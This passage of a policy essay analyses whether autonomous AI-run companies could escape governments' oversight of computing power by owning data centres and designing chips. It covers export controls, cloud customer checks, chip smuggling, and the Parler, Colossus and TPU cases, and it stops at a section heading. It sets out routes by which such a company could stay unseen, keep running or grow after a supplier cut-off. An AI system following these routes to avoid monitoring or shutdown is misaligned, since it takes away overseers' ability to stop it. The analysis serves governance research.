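# Could AI-run companies escape oversight of computing power by making their own chips?

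## What compute oversight is and what escaping it would mean

Compute oversight means monitoring and restricting AI development through the computing power, or compute, that AI systems need. Compute comes mainly from specialised chips running by the thousand in data centres. Only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips, build the machines that print them, or rent them out on a large scale, so a government that can give orders to those companies has leverage over all their customers. The United States has used this leverage since October 2022, mainly to limit what China can buy. The European Union instead requires extra safety work from developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train.

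Governments can use suppliers to oversee computing power only while companies depend on those suppliers. A company can take over steps in its supply chain that it used to pay others for, which economists call vertical integration. Each step it takes over leaves a government with fewer suppliers to regulate. Whether a company could take over enough steps to escape oversight is partly an engineering question and partly a legal one, and it is more pressing if no human runs the company.

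An autonomous AI enterprise is a company in which AI systems, rather than people, make the decisions, including what to buy and build. People may still own its shares or work in its buildings. Full autonomy is the extreme case, and a firm could approach it gradually, handing over purchasing first and strategy much later. An AI-run company that lost its compute would lose its management and much of its workforce, whereas a conventional shipping line that lost its cloud account would lose a tool. Cutting off compute is therefore an unusually direct way for an authority to halt an AI-run company, and the company has an ordinary commercial reason to want compute that nobody else can withdraw. It would have this reason even without hostile aims, though hostile aims would make the problem worse. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024),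 the fullest statement of the case for governing AI through its hardware, mentions the possibility that future models will pursue goals nobody intended and spread through networks like a computer worm.

### From quartz to rented cloud

AI chips start as quartz, which refiners turn into very pure silicon. Wafer makers grow the silicon into a single crystal and slice it into discs 30 centimetres across. The largest wafer makers are the Japanese firms Shin-Etsu and SUMCO. Later steps need photoresist (a light-sensitive coating), etching gases, and machines whose magnets contain rare earth metals. A few firms or a single country often dominate the supply of these inputs, as Japanese companies do for photoresist and China does for rare earths.

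The wafer then goes to a fab, a factory that builds up a chip's circuits layer by layer. For each layer a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the photoresist, other machines etch or deposit material along the pattern, and the cycle starts again. The finest layers of the most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, or EUV, and the Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells EUV machines, so its share of that market is 100 per cent. The older alternative, immersion DUV, sends deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. It can reach a node of about 7 nanometres if the fab exposes the same layer several times, which costs time and spoils more chips. (A node is a generation of chipmaking technology. Chipmakers name nodes in nanometres, smaller being newer, although the number stopped matching any real feature size years ago.)

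Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, and for the most advanced designs that is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* gives TSMC 75 per cent of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, against 6 per cent for Samsung and 5 per cent for SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry. Those figures cover chips of every generation, including the cheap ones in cars and washing machines, so they understate TSMC's position in AI. Sastry and colleagues reported that TSMC's share at nodes of 10 nanometres and below was about 90 per cent in 2020. They also reported that Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, based on figures from 2021 to 2023, but the large cloud companies have since put more of their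 own designs into service.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor. It is a vertical stack of ordinary memory chips (DRAM) that passes data to the processor far faster than memory elsewhere on the circuit board could. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, had 50 and 33 per cent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures relayed by SamMobile (2026), and the American firm Micron makes most of the rest. Samsung's share was only 15 per cent a year earlier, so the lead can shift quickly between the incumbents even while newcomers stay out.

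Packaging joins the processor and the memory into one unit. TSMC does much of this work, and specialist assembly and testing firms do some of the rest. Counterpoint Research found that AI-related demand for both advanced nodes and advanced packaging still exceeded supply in the third quarter of 2026, so a buyer with money and every necessary permit may still have to wait.

Finished chips go into servers, and servers into data centres. A data centre like the one that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 probably draws more than 100 megawatts, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 of that size existed in 2023. Most AI developers have not owned such data centres. They rent time on the chips from cloud providers, the largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A company that works its way up the supply chain towards making its own chips starts with data centres, where it can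 buy most of what it needs, and reaches the tightest bottlenecks last.

### Why regulators chose compute, and how the reasons have held up

Sastry and colleagues argued that compute is better suited to regulation than data, algorithms or trained models because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a highly concentrated supply chain. Almost three years later, some of these four properties hold up better than others.

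Training a frontier model is hard to overlook because it takes thousands of closely connected chips and a great deal of electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for overseeing AI and rated coarse detection through power consumption as deployable today. But electricity figures alone cannot show whether a building is being used for AI training or, say, a climate simulation, and nobody has published an error rate for detection by power use. Cloud providers know much more, since their billing records already contain chip-hours, chip types and network layout. Software classifiers using signals such as power and network use have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, though only where customers were cooperating. But a provider's records cover only its own machines, so they would not cover a company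 that left the cloud to run its own chips on its own premises.

Computing power is excludable because it depends on physical chips. Anyone can copy a published algorithm almost for free, but a chip that one company is using is unavailable to everyone else, and whoever holds it can shut other users out, for example by unplugging it. That is still true, but this power has always belonged to the chip's holder, and a government shares in it only if it can direct the holder or block the sale.

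The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, concluded in 2009 that those rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not lawfully import a chip could therefore lawfully rent the same chip in a third country. A November 2026 rule closed much of this gap.

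Hardware is easier to quantify than its use. An inspector can count chips, and each chip model has published specifications. American rules combine these specifications into a single number, total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 8,000. Some rules also try to measure use by counting the operations spent on training a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). An American order of October 2023 set reporting duties using a threshold also based on training compute, but a new administration revoked the order in January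 2025. Ansari objects that such schemes rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check, and that a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated when the compute behind frontier models doubles about every six months.

Concentration has, if anything, increased at the foundry step, where TSMC's share rose from 71 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to 75 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Ansari nevertheless argues that concentration will not keep hardware governance workable for much longer. Chips that meter their own use, one of the mechanisms an international treaty would most need, would take 18 months to four years to develop and perhaps four more years to become widespread.

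The two observations are compatible, because a leader's share of the world market is weak evidence of what an excluded buyer could find elsewhere. SMIC has stayed at 5 per cent throughout. In memory, Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* shows the Chinese maker CXMT going from 4 to 10 per cent of all DRAM in the year to mid-2026. That figure covers DRAM of every kind, so it is not evidence that CXMT can supply HBM in volume. A buyer whom TSMC has to refuse needs only one competent supplier outside the reach of the controls. For the question of escape, whether that supplier exists probably matters more than whether the leader has 71 or 75 per cent.

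### Seeing and stopping

A step in a supply chain with very few suppliers is a chokepoint, and it gives a government two separate powers. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), a study of how states exploit the central hubs of global networks, distinguishes between them. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). The banking message network SWIFT provided both powers. American officials used its records to trace terrorist financing after 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under Western pressure.

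For chips, seeing means knowing who has how much compute and where, and stopping means preventing someone from getting more. To see a company's purchases, a government needs a truthful record from only one of the steps the company cannot do without. The chip designer's sales records are enough, for example, even if the data centre's owner discloses nothing. To stop the company, the government needs every capable supplier at one of those steps to refuse to sell, because the company can buy from any that doesn't. Stopping also works mainly on future deliveries. Chips the company has already installed keep running after the seller stops supplying it, unless somebody has built in a way to disable them, and Ansari counts enforcement built into the hardware among the least mature mechanisms.

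The power to refuse sales can also undermine the power to track them. Sastry and colleagues list decoupling among the risks of governing compute, because buyers who fear refusal have a reason to find or build other sources. Once they do, the government loses both the sales records and the power to refuse.

### US chip export rules in late 2026

An export control requires a licence before listed goods, software or services may go to certain buyers or countries. The American controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised and widened them a year later. They mainly target Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places also needs a licence to have the chips delivered elsewhere.

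The Bureau presumes it will deny such applications for most advanced chips. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made an exception for chips exported from the United States to China and Macau if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 falls within those limits. Officials now judge these applications case by case, under conditions that use both powers of a chokepoint. Some conditions restrict sales. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers, and the sale must not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from them. Other conditions help officials see what is being sold and who uses it. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment, the buyer must screen its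 own customers, and the applicant must list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) brought rental under control on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on abroad, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, wherever it is, that supplies a significant volume of compute to companies from the embargoed countries or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's briefing, gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, summed across sites that operate as a linked whole. That is about 570 chips at the 21,000 TPP limit, a small cluster by frontier standards. The control also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Operators already serving them have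 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that chips will end up with prohibited buyers. Companies with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt as long as the seller files reports. The rule also rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide licensing that the government never enforced.

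A company that designs its own chip and orders it from a foundry faces a further obstacle, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The easiest way to overcome the presumption is for the designer to have official status as approved or authorised, and the Bureau (2026) has given designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval. The November rule removes some of the other ways to overcome it for designers in places that need a licence for AI chips.

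Further up the supply chain, the Bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) added restrictions on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Under a foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad using American technology, software or equipment, so its rules can apply to a foundry in Taiwan.

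Congress may soon add more export controls. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* an effort to include three such bills in the annual defence bill. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would for at least 18 months ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, which is a generation ahead of the H200, as Faisal (2026) describes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The ban would replace a presumption that such sales will be refused. Another, the Chip Security Act, concerns the government's ability to track exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a committee version that gives the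 Commerce Department up to a year to require a way of verifying that exported chips have not been diverted, such as a location check or periodic audits.

Nearly every test in these rules depends on where the chips are going or where the buyer and its parent have their headquarters. An AI-run company in Texas needs no export licence to buy chips for a data centre in Texas. The government has shown that it can use the chokepoints against foreign buyers, but it would need different legal authority to use them to stop a domestic company.

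### Three grades of escape

"Escape" can mean several things, and a company might manage one without the others.

The mildest form of escape is being unseen, which means that no authority knows, even roughly, how much compute the company has. This defeats only monitoring. An unseen company may still depend entirely on a supplier that could stop selling to it at any time. Staying unseen also becomes harder as the company grows, for the same reasons that compute is detectable.

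Escaping oversight can also mean continuing to operate after a cut-off, when suppliers stop serving a buyer because the law compels them or because they choose to. A company that rents all its computing power stops when the cloud provider closes its account. A company that owns its chips, its building and a source of power keeps going until the hardware wears out and the spare parts are gone, and it can do this openly. The useful measure is how many months or years it can operate without a delivery.

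Growing after a cut-off is the hardest. At every chokepoint between the raw materials and the data centre, the company needs either its own production or a willing outside supplier that the controls do not reach. Its growth has to be measured against everyone else's, since a company that grows slowly may still fall behind. If the compute behind frontier models keeps doubling every six months, a company that was level with the frontier at the cut-off and then added no compute would have a quarter of the frontier's compute after one year and a sixteenth after two. Better algorithms would soften this disadvantage, since they allow more capable models on the same chips.

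All three concern controls that work through suppliers, and a company that escapes those controls is still subject to the law. A company with its own fab still occupies land, draws power from a grid, employs technicians and holds bank accounts, and the state where it operates can tax it, inspect it, fine it or send officers to shut it down. In one respect integration makes the state's task easier, because a fab is an enormous building that is harder to hide or move than a cloud account. But without the supplier as an intermediary, a government that used to act by instructing ASML or TSMC has to act on the company directly.

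How much that weakens the government's control depends on where the company is. Supply chain controls are most valuable where direct enforcement is weak: when the company is on foreign soil, when no domestic law yet forbids what it is doing, or when an emergency develops faster than the courts can act. If a government is willing and able to act against a self-sufficient company, the company has gained time and bargaining power, and perhaps not much more. It would be beyond the law altogether only if its host state declined to act, or if it could resist a state that tried.

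## Companies that leave the cloud for their own data centres

Owning a data centre instead of renting space in one is the most limited form of vertical integration open to a company that depends on computing power, and many firms have done it for ordinary commercial reasons. Dropbox moved most of its customers' files from Amazon's servers to its own in 2015 and 2016, and later told investors that the change had saved about $75 million over two years. Leaving the cloud is therefore poor evidence of any motive beyond cutting hosting costs. It still matters to oversight because a cloud provider takes payment every month, runs the machines and can switch them off the same day, whereas a chipmaker's dealings with a buyer may end at delivery.

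### How customer checks would work

The most detailed American plan for using that position is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule the Commerce Department proposed that January. It would require American cloud providers to collect every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address and telephone number, and the internet addresses used to reach the account. Providers would also have to verify the identity of each foreign customer and of anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of it or exercised "substantial control" over it. Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would have to do the same.

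American customers would supply the details, but the provider would not have to verify them. An AI-run company registered in Texas would therefore avoid verification unless it had a foreign beneficial owner. A foreign AI-run company would face the full check, but the proposal counts only natural persons as beneficial owners. If an AI system exercised substantial control over the company, the provider would have no one to list as exercising it. The provider would record any people who held at least a quarter of the shares, and if nobody held that much, it might record no one.

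The second part of the proposal would give a provider 15 days to report any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The Department would define such models in technical terms, possibly by the amount of compute used in training. Each report would include the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and the customer's arrangements for protecting the finished model from theft. A provider could not avoid the duty through deliberate ignorance, because the proposal's definition of "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability and wilful avoidance of the facts.

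Finally, the Secretary of Commerce could order cloud providers to refuse or restrict accounts for one foreign person or for customers from a whole country. The Secretary would first have to investigate and find a pattern of malicious cyber activity. Providers would then have at least 180 days before they had to act, and the order would lapse after a year unless the Secretary extended it. That much notice may be fair to providers, but it makes the power useless in an emergency. A company could use the time to buy and install a good deal of its own hardware.

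All of this applies only to rented machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined the service broadly, including whole servers reserved for a single customer, but in every case the customer contracts with someone else for access to hardware it does not manage or control. A company that trains a model on its own chips has no provider to check it, report it or refuse it service.

### The proposal has stalled

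The Department expected to require compliance within a year of issuing a final rule, but it does not appear to have issued one. As of April 2026, the last step that Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, had recorded was the close of public comments on 29 April 2024. AGORA, another such database, also lists the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

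The training reports have also lost their legal basis, because the new administration revoked the October 2023 order they relied on. The identity checks and the power to refuse service are based on an older order, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. The revocation did not affect that order, so the Department could probably finish those parts of the rule without going to Congress.

Congress has also been working on remote access. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote use of controlled chips to the export control statute. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. In June, two House members introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), that bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. One of its sponsors, Josh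 Gottheimer, said it would give companies the legal clarity to do so, but the bill would not require them to look for misuse.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 is the only one of these measures in force, and it is about China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule aims to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing limits. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* says the rule "materially narrows" the old carve-out for cloud services, so part of it remains. Chips that an American provider buys and installs at home involve no export, so the rule does not seem to reach them, whoever the tenant is. Details may still change, as the public can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster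 suggests that industry consider commenting on the size threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

As of December 2026, American cloud providers must obey sanctions lists, but they have no general duty to establish who their customers are or to report what those customers train. They can mostly decide for themselves whether to refuse a domestic customer, and Amazon very publicly refused one in 2021.

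### Parler: five weeks offline

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, rented its servers from Amazon Web Services. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that service would end the following night. Amazon said that over the previous weeks it had flagged 98 posts that encouraged violence, and that Parler could not reliably moderate such material. Google and Apple removed the app from their stores at about the same time. The site went offline early on 11 January.

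John Matze, Parler's chief executive, told users that the company had avoided Amazon's proprietary tools so that it could move, and that the site might be down for up to a week. A holding page appeared after about a week, but users could not log in until 15 February, five weeks after the site went down. Matze said that Parler's email and text-message providers and its lawyers left on the same day as Amazon.

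Parler sued Amazon for reinstatement, and on 21 January Judge Barbara Rothstein of the federal court in Seattle declined to order it. Parler argued that it was entitled to 30 days' notice, but the judge read the contract as letting Amazon immediately suspend a customer that breached it. Parler dropped the federal case in March and sued again in a state court.

Parler rebuilt its software but ran it on another company's hardware. Its new host was SkySilk, a small cloud company in Los Angeles. Parler had also moved its domain name to the registrar Epik, and DDoS-Guard, a Russian-owned firm, shielded its holding page from attacks. It had replaced its old suppliers with others that were willing to serve it. Parler's parent company acquired data centres only in September 2022, when it bought Dynascale, a Californian cloud business. Seven months later it sold the social network to a media company,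 which took it offline.

Parler lost only five weeks when Amazon refused to host it, because a social network needs ordinary web servers, which hundreds of companies rent out. A company that needed tens of thousands of connected AI chips would find far fewer providers, and most of those would be rivals or customers of the firm that had just refused it. Parler's managers could also spend those five weeks contacting hosting companies, whereas an AI-run company would have lost its management along with its compute. Anyone designing such a company for resilience would want at least enough hardware on the premises to keep the management running, which is a much smaller purchase than a training cluster.

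### Colossus: 122 days to build

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, went the whole way to a training cluster. It began as a tenant. Musk said that the company trained its Grok 2 model on about 24,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips rented from Oracle. In July 2024 talks about a much larger rental, reportedly worth $10 billion, came to an end, and Musk announced that xAI would build the next system itself because its competitiveness depended on being faster than anyone else. Fear of a cut-off did not come into it. The motive was speed, and any AI company has that motive.

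xAI built its own data centre, Colossus, in a disused Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI says it had the site running with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips 122 days after starting work. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that 19 days passed between installing the first equipment and starting the first training run. xAI doubled the number of chips within about another three months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) put the system in March 2025 at 200,000 chips, $7 billion of hardware and 300 megawatts of power, and ranked it as the largest known AI supercomputer at the time.

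xAI needed only 122 days partly because the building already stood and industrial power lines ran nearby. It also avoided waiting for grid power, usually the slowest step, by generating electricity on site. Memphis's utility could supply only about 8 megawatts at first, so xAI brought in trailer-mounted gas turbines, rented from energy companies, and Tesla batteries to smooth the load. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's federal power producer, approved 150 megawatts for the site in November 2024, several months after training had begun. xAI still depended on the energy system, since the turbines burned gas delivered through a pipeline it did not own.

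The turbines also caused most of the legal trouble. xAI first ran them without an air-pollution permit, arguing that temporary units did not need one. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, photographed the site from the air in spring 2025 and counted 35 turbines with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts. In June it gave notice that it intended to sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. In July the Shelby County Health Department issued a permit, valid until 2 January 2027, for 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts. The turbines had by then been running for about a year, and the county never stopped the cluster from operating.

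xAI still depended on outsiders for nearly everything inside the building. Nvidia supplied the chips and much of the networking, and Dell and Super Micro assembled the servers. Investors put in some $12 billion during 2024. xAI (which SpaceX has since bought) had got rid of its landlord and kept all the suppliers behind the landlord. SpaceX's plan for a chip factory is an attempt to go further up the same chain.

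Of the two cases, Colossus is the better guide to what a well-funded AI-run company could do. Such a company could plausibly leave the cloud in under a year if it had several billion dollars, a suitable building, a tolerant local authority and a place near the front of Nvidia's queue. Money is probably the easiest of these to get. Nvidia decides who gets a place near the front, and it might refuse one to a company already under suspicion.

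### What a regulator loses and what stays in view

When a customer moves onto its own machines, the biggest loss for oversight is the cloud provider's bills, which are an independent record of how much computing the customer uses. After the move, only the company has that information. A developer running 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent of their rated speed, which is typical of large training runs, would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about three days. It would still have a legal duty to notify the European Commission if it meant to sell the model in Europe, but no third party would have records showing that it had failed to do so.

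Leaving the cloud also removes a quick way to stop a company, which is for its cloud provider to cut it off. Amazon needed a day and a half to shut Parler down. Nvidia could not have done the same to Colossus, because it had already delivered the chips. To shut Colossus down, a government would have needed a court order, an inspector with the power to close the site, or the cooperation of the gas and electricity companies. The energy companies' help would be valuable because a 300-megawatt site cannot easily change its energy supplier, though on-site batteries and a second fuel source would delay a shutdown.

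A very large data centre is still hard to hide. Nvidia knew how many chips it had sold to xAI, and the server makers knew where they had sent them. The utility had a request for more power than most factories use, and the county had a permit application listing each turbine. Even without these records, a charity with a hired aircraft could count the generators and roughly estimate how much electricity they produced. An authority checking whether a company in Memphis owned a very large computer would have found out within weeks, probably from the newspapers.

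This evidence cannot show what the computers are doing, and it gets weaker as the site gets smaller. A company with 1,000 H100s needs only a megawatt or two, about as much as one or two large supermarkets, so no one would charter an aircraft to inspect it. That is far too few chips to train a frontier model, but enough to run many copies of an existing one, and in an AI-run company those copies do the work of staff. At this scale, a government's main evidence about company-owned machines is the chip seller's records, so it matters how accurately those records show where the chips end up.

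### Chip smuggling and its prosecution

Estimates are not very accurate for chips that change hands after the first sale. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is too wide to give a precise count, but the middle estimate is larger than the whole first stage of Colossus, and even 10,000 chips would make a serious cluster if a single buyer held all of them. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after the US tightened its rules that spring.

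Prosecutors have so far caught a fraction of this. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty in a case over at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips that they had exported or tried to export in the seven months to May 2025. The authorities had seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme involving about $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in South-East Asia. The US government has also started to put pressure on other governments. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and new licence requirements, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

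Nvidia long said it had no evidence that its chips were being diverted. But on 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that smugglers had got the company's advanced chips into China.

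Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and that American officials suspect of passing them on. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would do so. A Justice Department official has said the department has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Senators also wanted to know how many chips had been diverted. McGuire's commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, treats that question as still open after the hearing.

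A company that had lost its lawful suppliers might therefore be able to buy some chips on the black market, at a higher price and without a warranty or technical support. It would still depend on the chokepoints, because smugglers can only resell chips that Nvidia has designed and TSMC has made. Past smuggling suggests that governments struggle to stop sales completely, but it is much weaker evidence that a buyer could keep growing on smuggled chips, because the largest known schemes ended in indictments.

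Huang told the senators that no company could stop smuggling alone, and that Nvidia had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect it. Buyers who are free to leave such software switched off need to reveal very little about their data centres. If a government required every buyer to run it, the chip seller could see some of what a cloud provider can see in a working data centre, even on machines the customer owns outright.

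## AI companies that design their own chips

A chip seller can monitor a company's machines only while that company buys its chips, and several of the largest AI companies now design their own. Google has done so for more than a decade, Amazon followed, and OpenAI unveiled its first AI chip in June 2026. Each now does much of Nvidia's job itself, but none manufactures the chips it designs, so all three depend on the same kinds of supplier as Nvidia.

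### Google's TPU

Google's chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), specialises in multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of the work in AI. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, people at Google had talked about special hardware for AI since 2006. The company acted in 2013, when it realised that it would need twice as many data centres to use AI at any real scale. TPUs went into production in 2016. Google had an ordinary commercial motive, as xAI did when it left the cloud.

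Google decides how the chip computes, how thousands of chips connect, and how its software translates a model into instructions for them. It then needs a partner to help turn that design into a layout that a factory can print. For Ironwood, the seventh generation, the partner was the American chip company Broadcom. According to Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*, TSMC makes Ironwood on a 3-nanometre process, using its own packaging method, and up to 9,216 of the chips work together as one "pod". Google doesn't make the chips' high-bandwidth memory, which totals about 1.77 petabytes per pod, or 192 gigabytes per chip, according to TrendForce, a market research firm.

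Google split its eighth-generation TPU into two chips, one for training models and one for inference, which means running finished models. Broadcom works on the training chip and MediaTek of Taiwan on the inference chip, at a cost 20 to 30 per cent lower, according to a summary on the technology news site daily.dev. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* reports talks with a third design firm, Marvell. Google can therefore make its design partners compete for its business, and could probably replace one within a generation or two. But TSMC makes all these chips, so Google has no such choice of foundry.

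Estimates of how many TPUs Google will ship in 2026 cluster around 4 million. Fubon Research, an analyst firm, expects Nvidia to ship 8.2 million data-centre processors that year, according to Tom's Hardware. For 2028, Peddie forecasts 7 million TPUs, Fubon 12 to 15 million, and The Next Web more than 35 million, which it presents as Google's own projection. These forecasts differ fivefold, so they support little more than the prediction that shipments will grow. Fubon thinks Google may have to use Intel's factories as well as TSMC's to reach its target, so Google could gain a second foundry just because it needs the capacity, even if nobody threatens its supply from TSMC.

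Google probably has more AI computing power than any other company. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, ranked it first at the end of 2025 because of its own TPU chips, although Nvidia's chips still account for over 60 per cent of the compute in all AI chips. These are rough estimates. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's numbers from its reported revenue, but Google doesn't sell the TPUs it installs in its own data centres. Companies that design chips for their own use therefore leave no sales records, which would make their compute easier to count. The best substitute is the order book of the foundry that makes the chips.

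Google also supplies TPUs to other AI companies, at first by renting them out in its own cloud. In 2026 it began shipping whole TPU systems to buyers, and it expects most of the revenue from those sales in 2027. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told investors in October that it had more than 100 significant TPU customers and was now placing systems in customers' own data centres (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Oracle will rent out TPUs from 2027.

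The largest known outside customer for Google's TPUs is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *AI: Google's TPU Moment*, Parekh (2026) adds up the commitments in Anthropic's stock market filing and finds that roughly $400 billion of nearly $800 billion is linked to TPUs, including $161.2 billion in five-year leases arranged through Broadcom. Part of the $400 billion is a general contract with Google's cloud, so the TPU share may be lower. From 2027, Anthropic will get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom, according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. That is nearly twelve times the power of xAI's Colossus in March 2025.

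### OpenAI's chip and Amazon's

OpenAI considered going much further than Google by building its own foundries, but put chip design first because foundries would cost too much and take too long, according to a Reuters report relayed by Fortune (2024) in October 2024. It had about 20 chip engineers at the time, including former TPU designers, and hoped to have a chip by 2026. Tesla and SpaceX have since taken up the idea of an AI company having its own chip factory.

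OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño, arrived roughly on time, although an internal target of the second quarter of 2026 had slipped by at least a quarter. OpenAI's engineers defined what the chip should do, Broadcom designed it with them, and TSMC makes and packages it. Celestica, a Canadian electronics manufacturer, builds it into complete systems. OpenAI says the chip took nine months from design to production and that its own AI models sped up the work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from hiring the team to handing over the finished design, which is still very fast. An AI-run company would probably find design the easiest part of chip supply to take over, because designers do nearly all of it on computers.

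The chip also performs well. Shan and colleagues watched tests in OpenAI's laboratory in which Jalapeño did more work per unit of electricity than any Nvidia, AMD or Google chip they had been able to test. But OpenAI supplied the figures, and they think it would be fairer to compare Jalapeño with Nvidia's newer Rubin, which was already reaching customers while Jalapeño existed only as engineering samples. OpenAI planned to start using Jalapeño by the end of 2026.

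For now, Jalapeño does little to reduce OpenAI's dependence on other chip companies. It is for inference, so OpenAI still needs other companies' chips for training. Parekh cites Jensen Huang's statement that OpenAI has committed to spend roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers by 2030, and a report that OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs. OpenAI may get a second manufacturer for its own chips. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* reports that the head of OpenAI's Korean office said in September that the two companies were working on "joint production and research" for next-generation chips.

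Amazon's equivalent is Trainium, designed by Annapurna Labs, which Amazon bought in 2015. Like Google, Amazon both uses its chips and rents them out. Project Rainier, its cluster of second-generation Trainium chips in Indiana, serves Anthropic, which in 2026 still described Amazon as its primary cloud and training partner. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic's amended filing commits it to pay Amazon at least $110.0 billion.

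### Which suppliers could still say no

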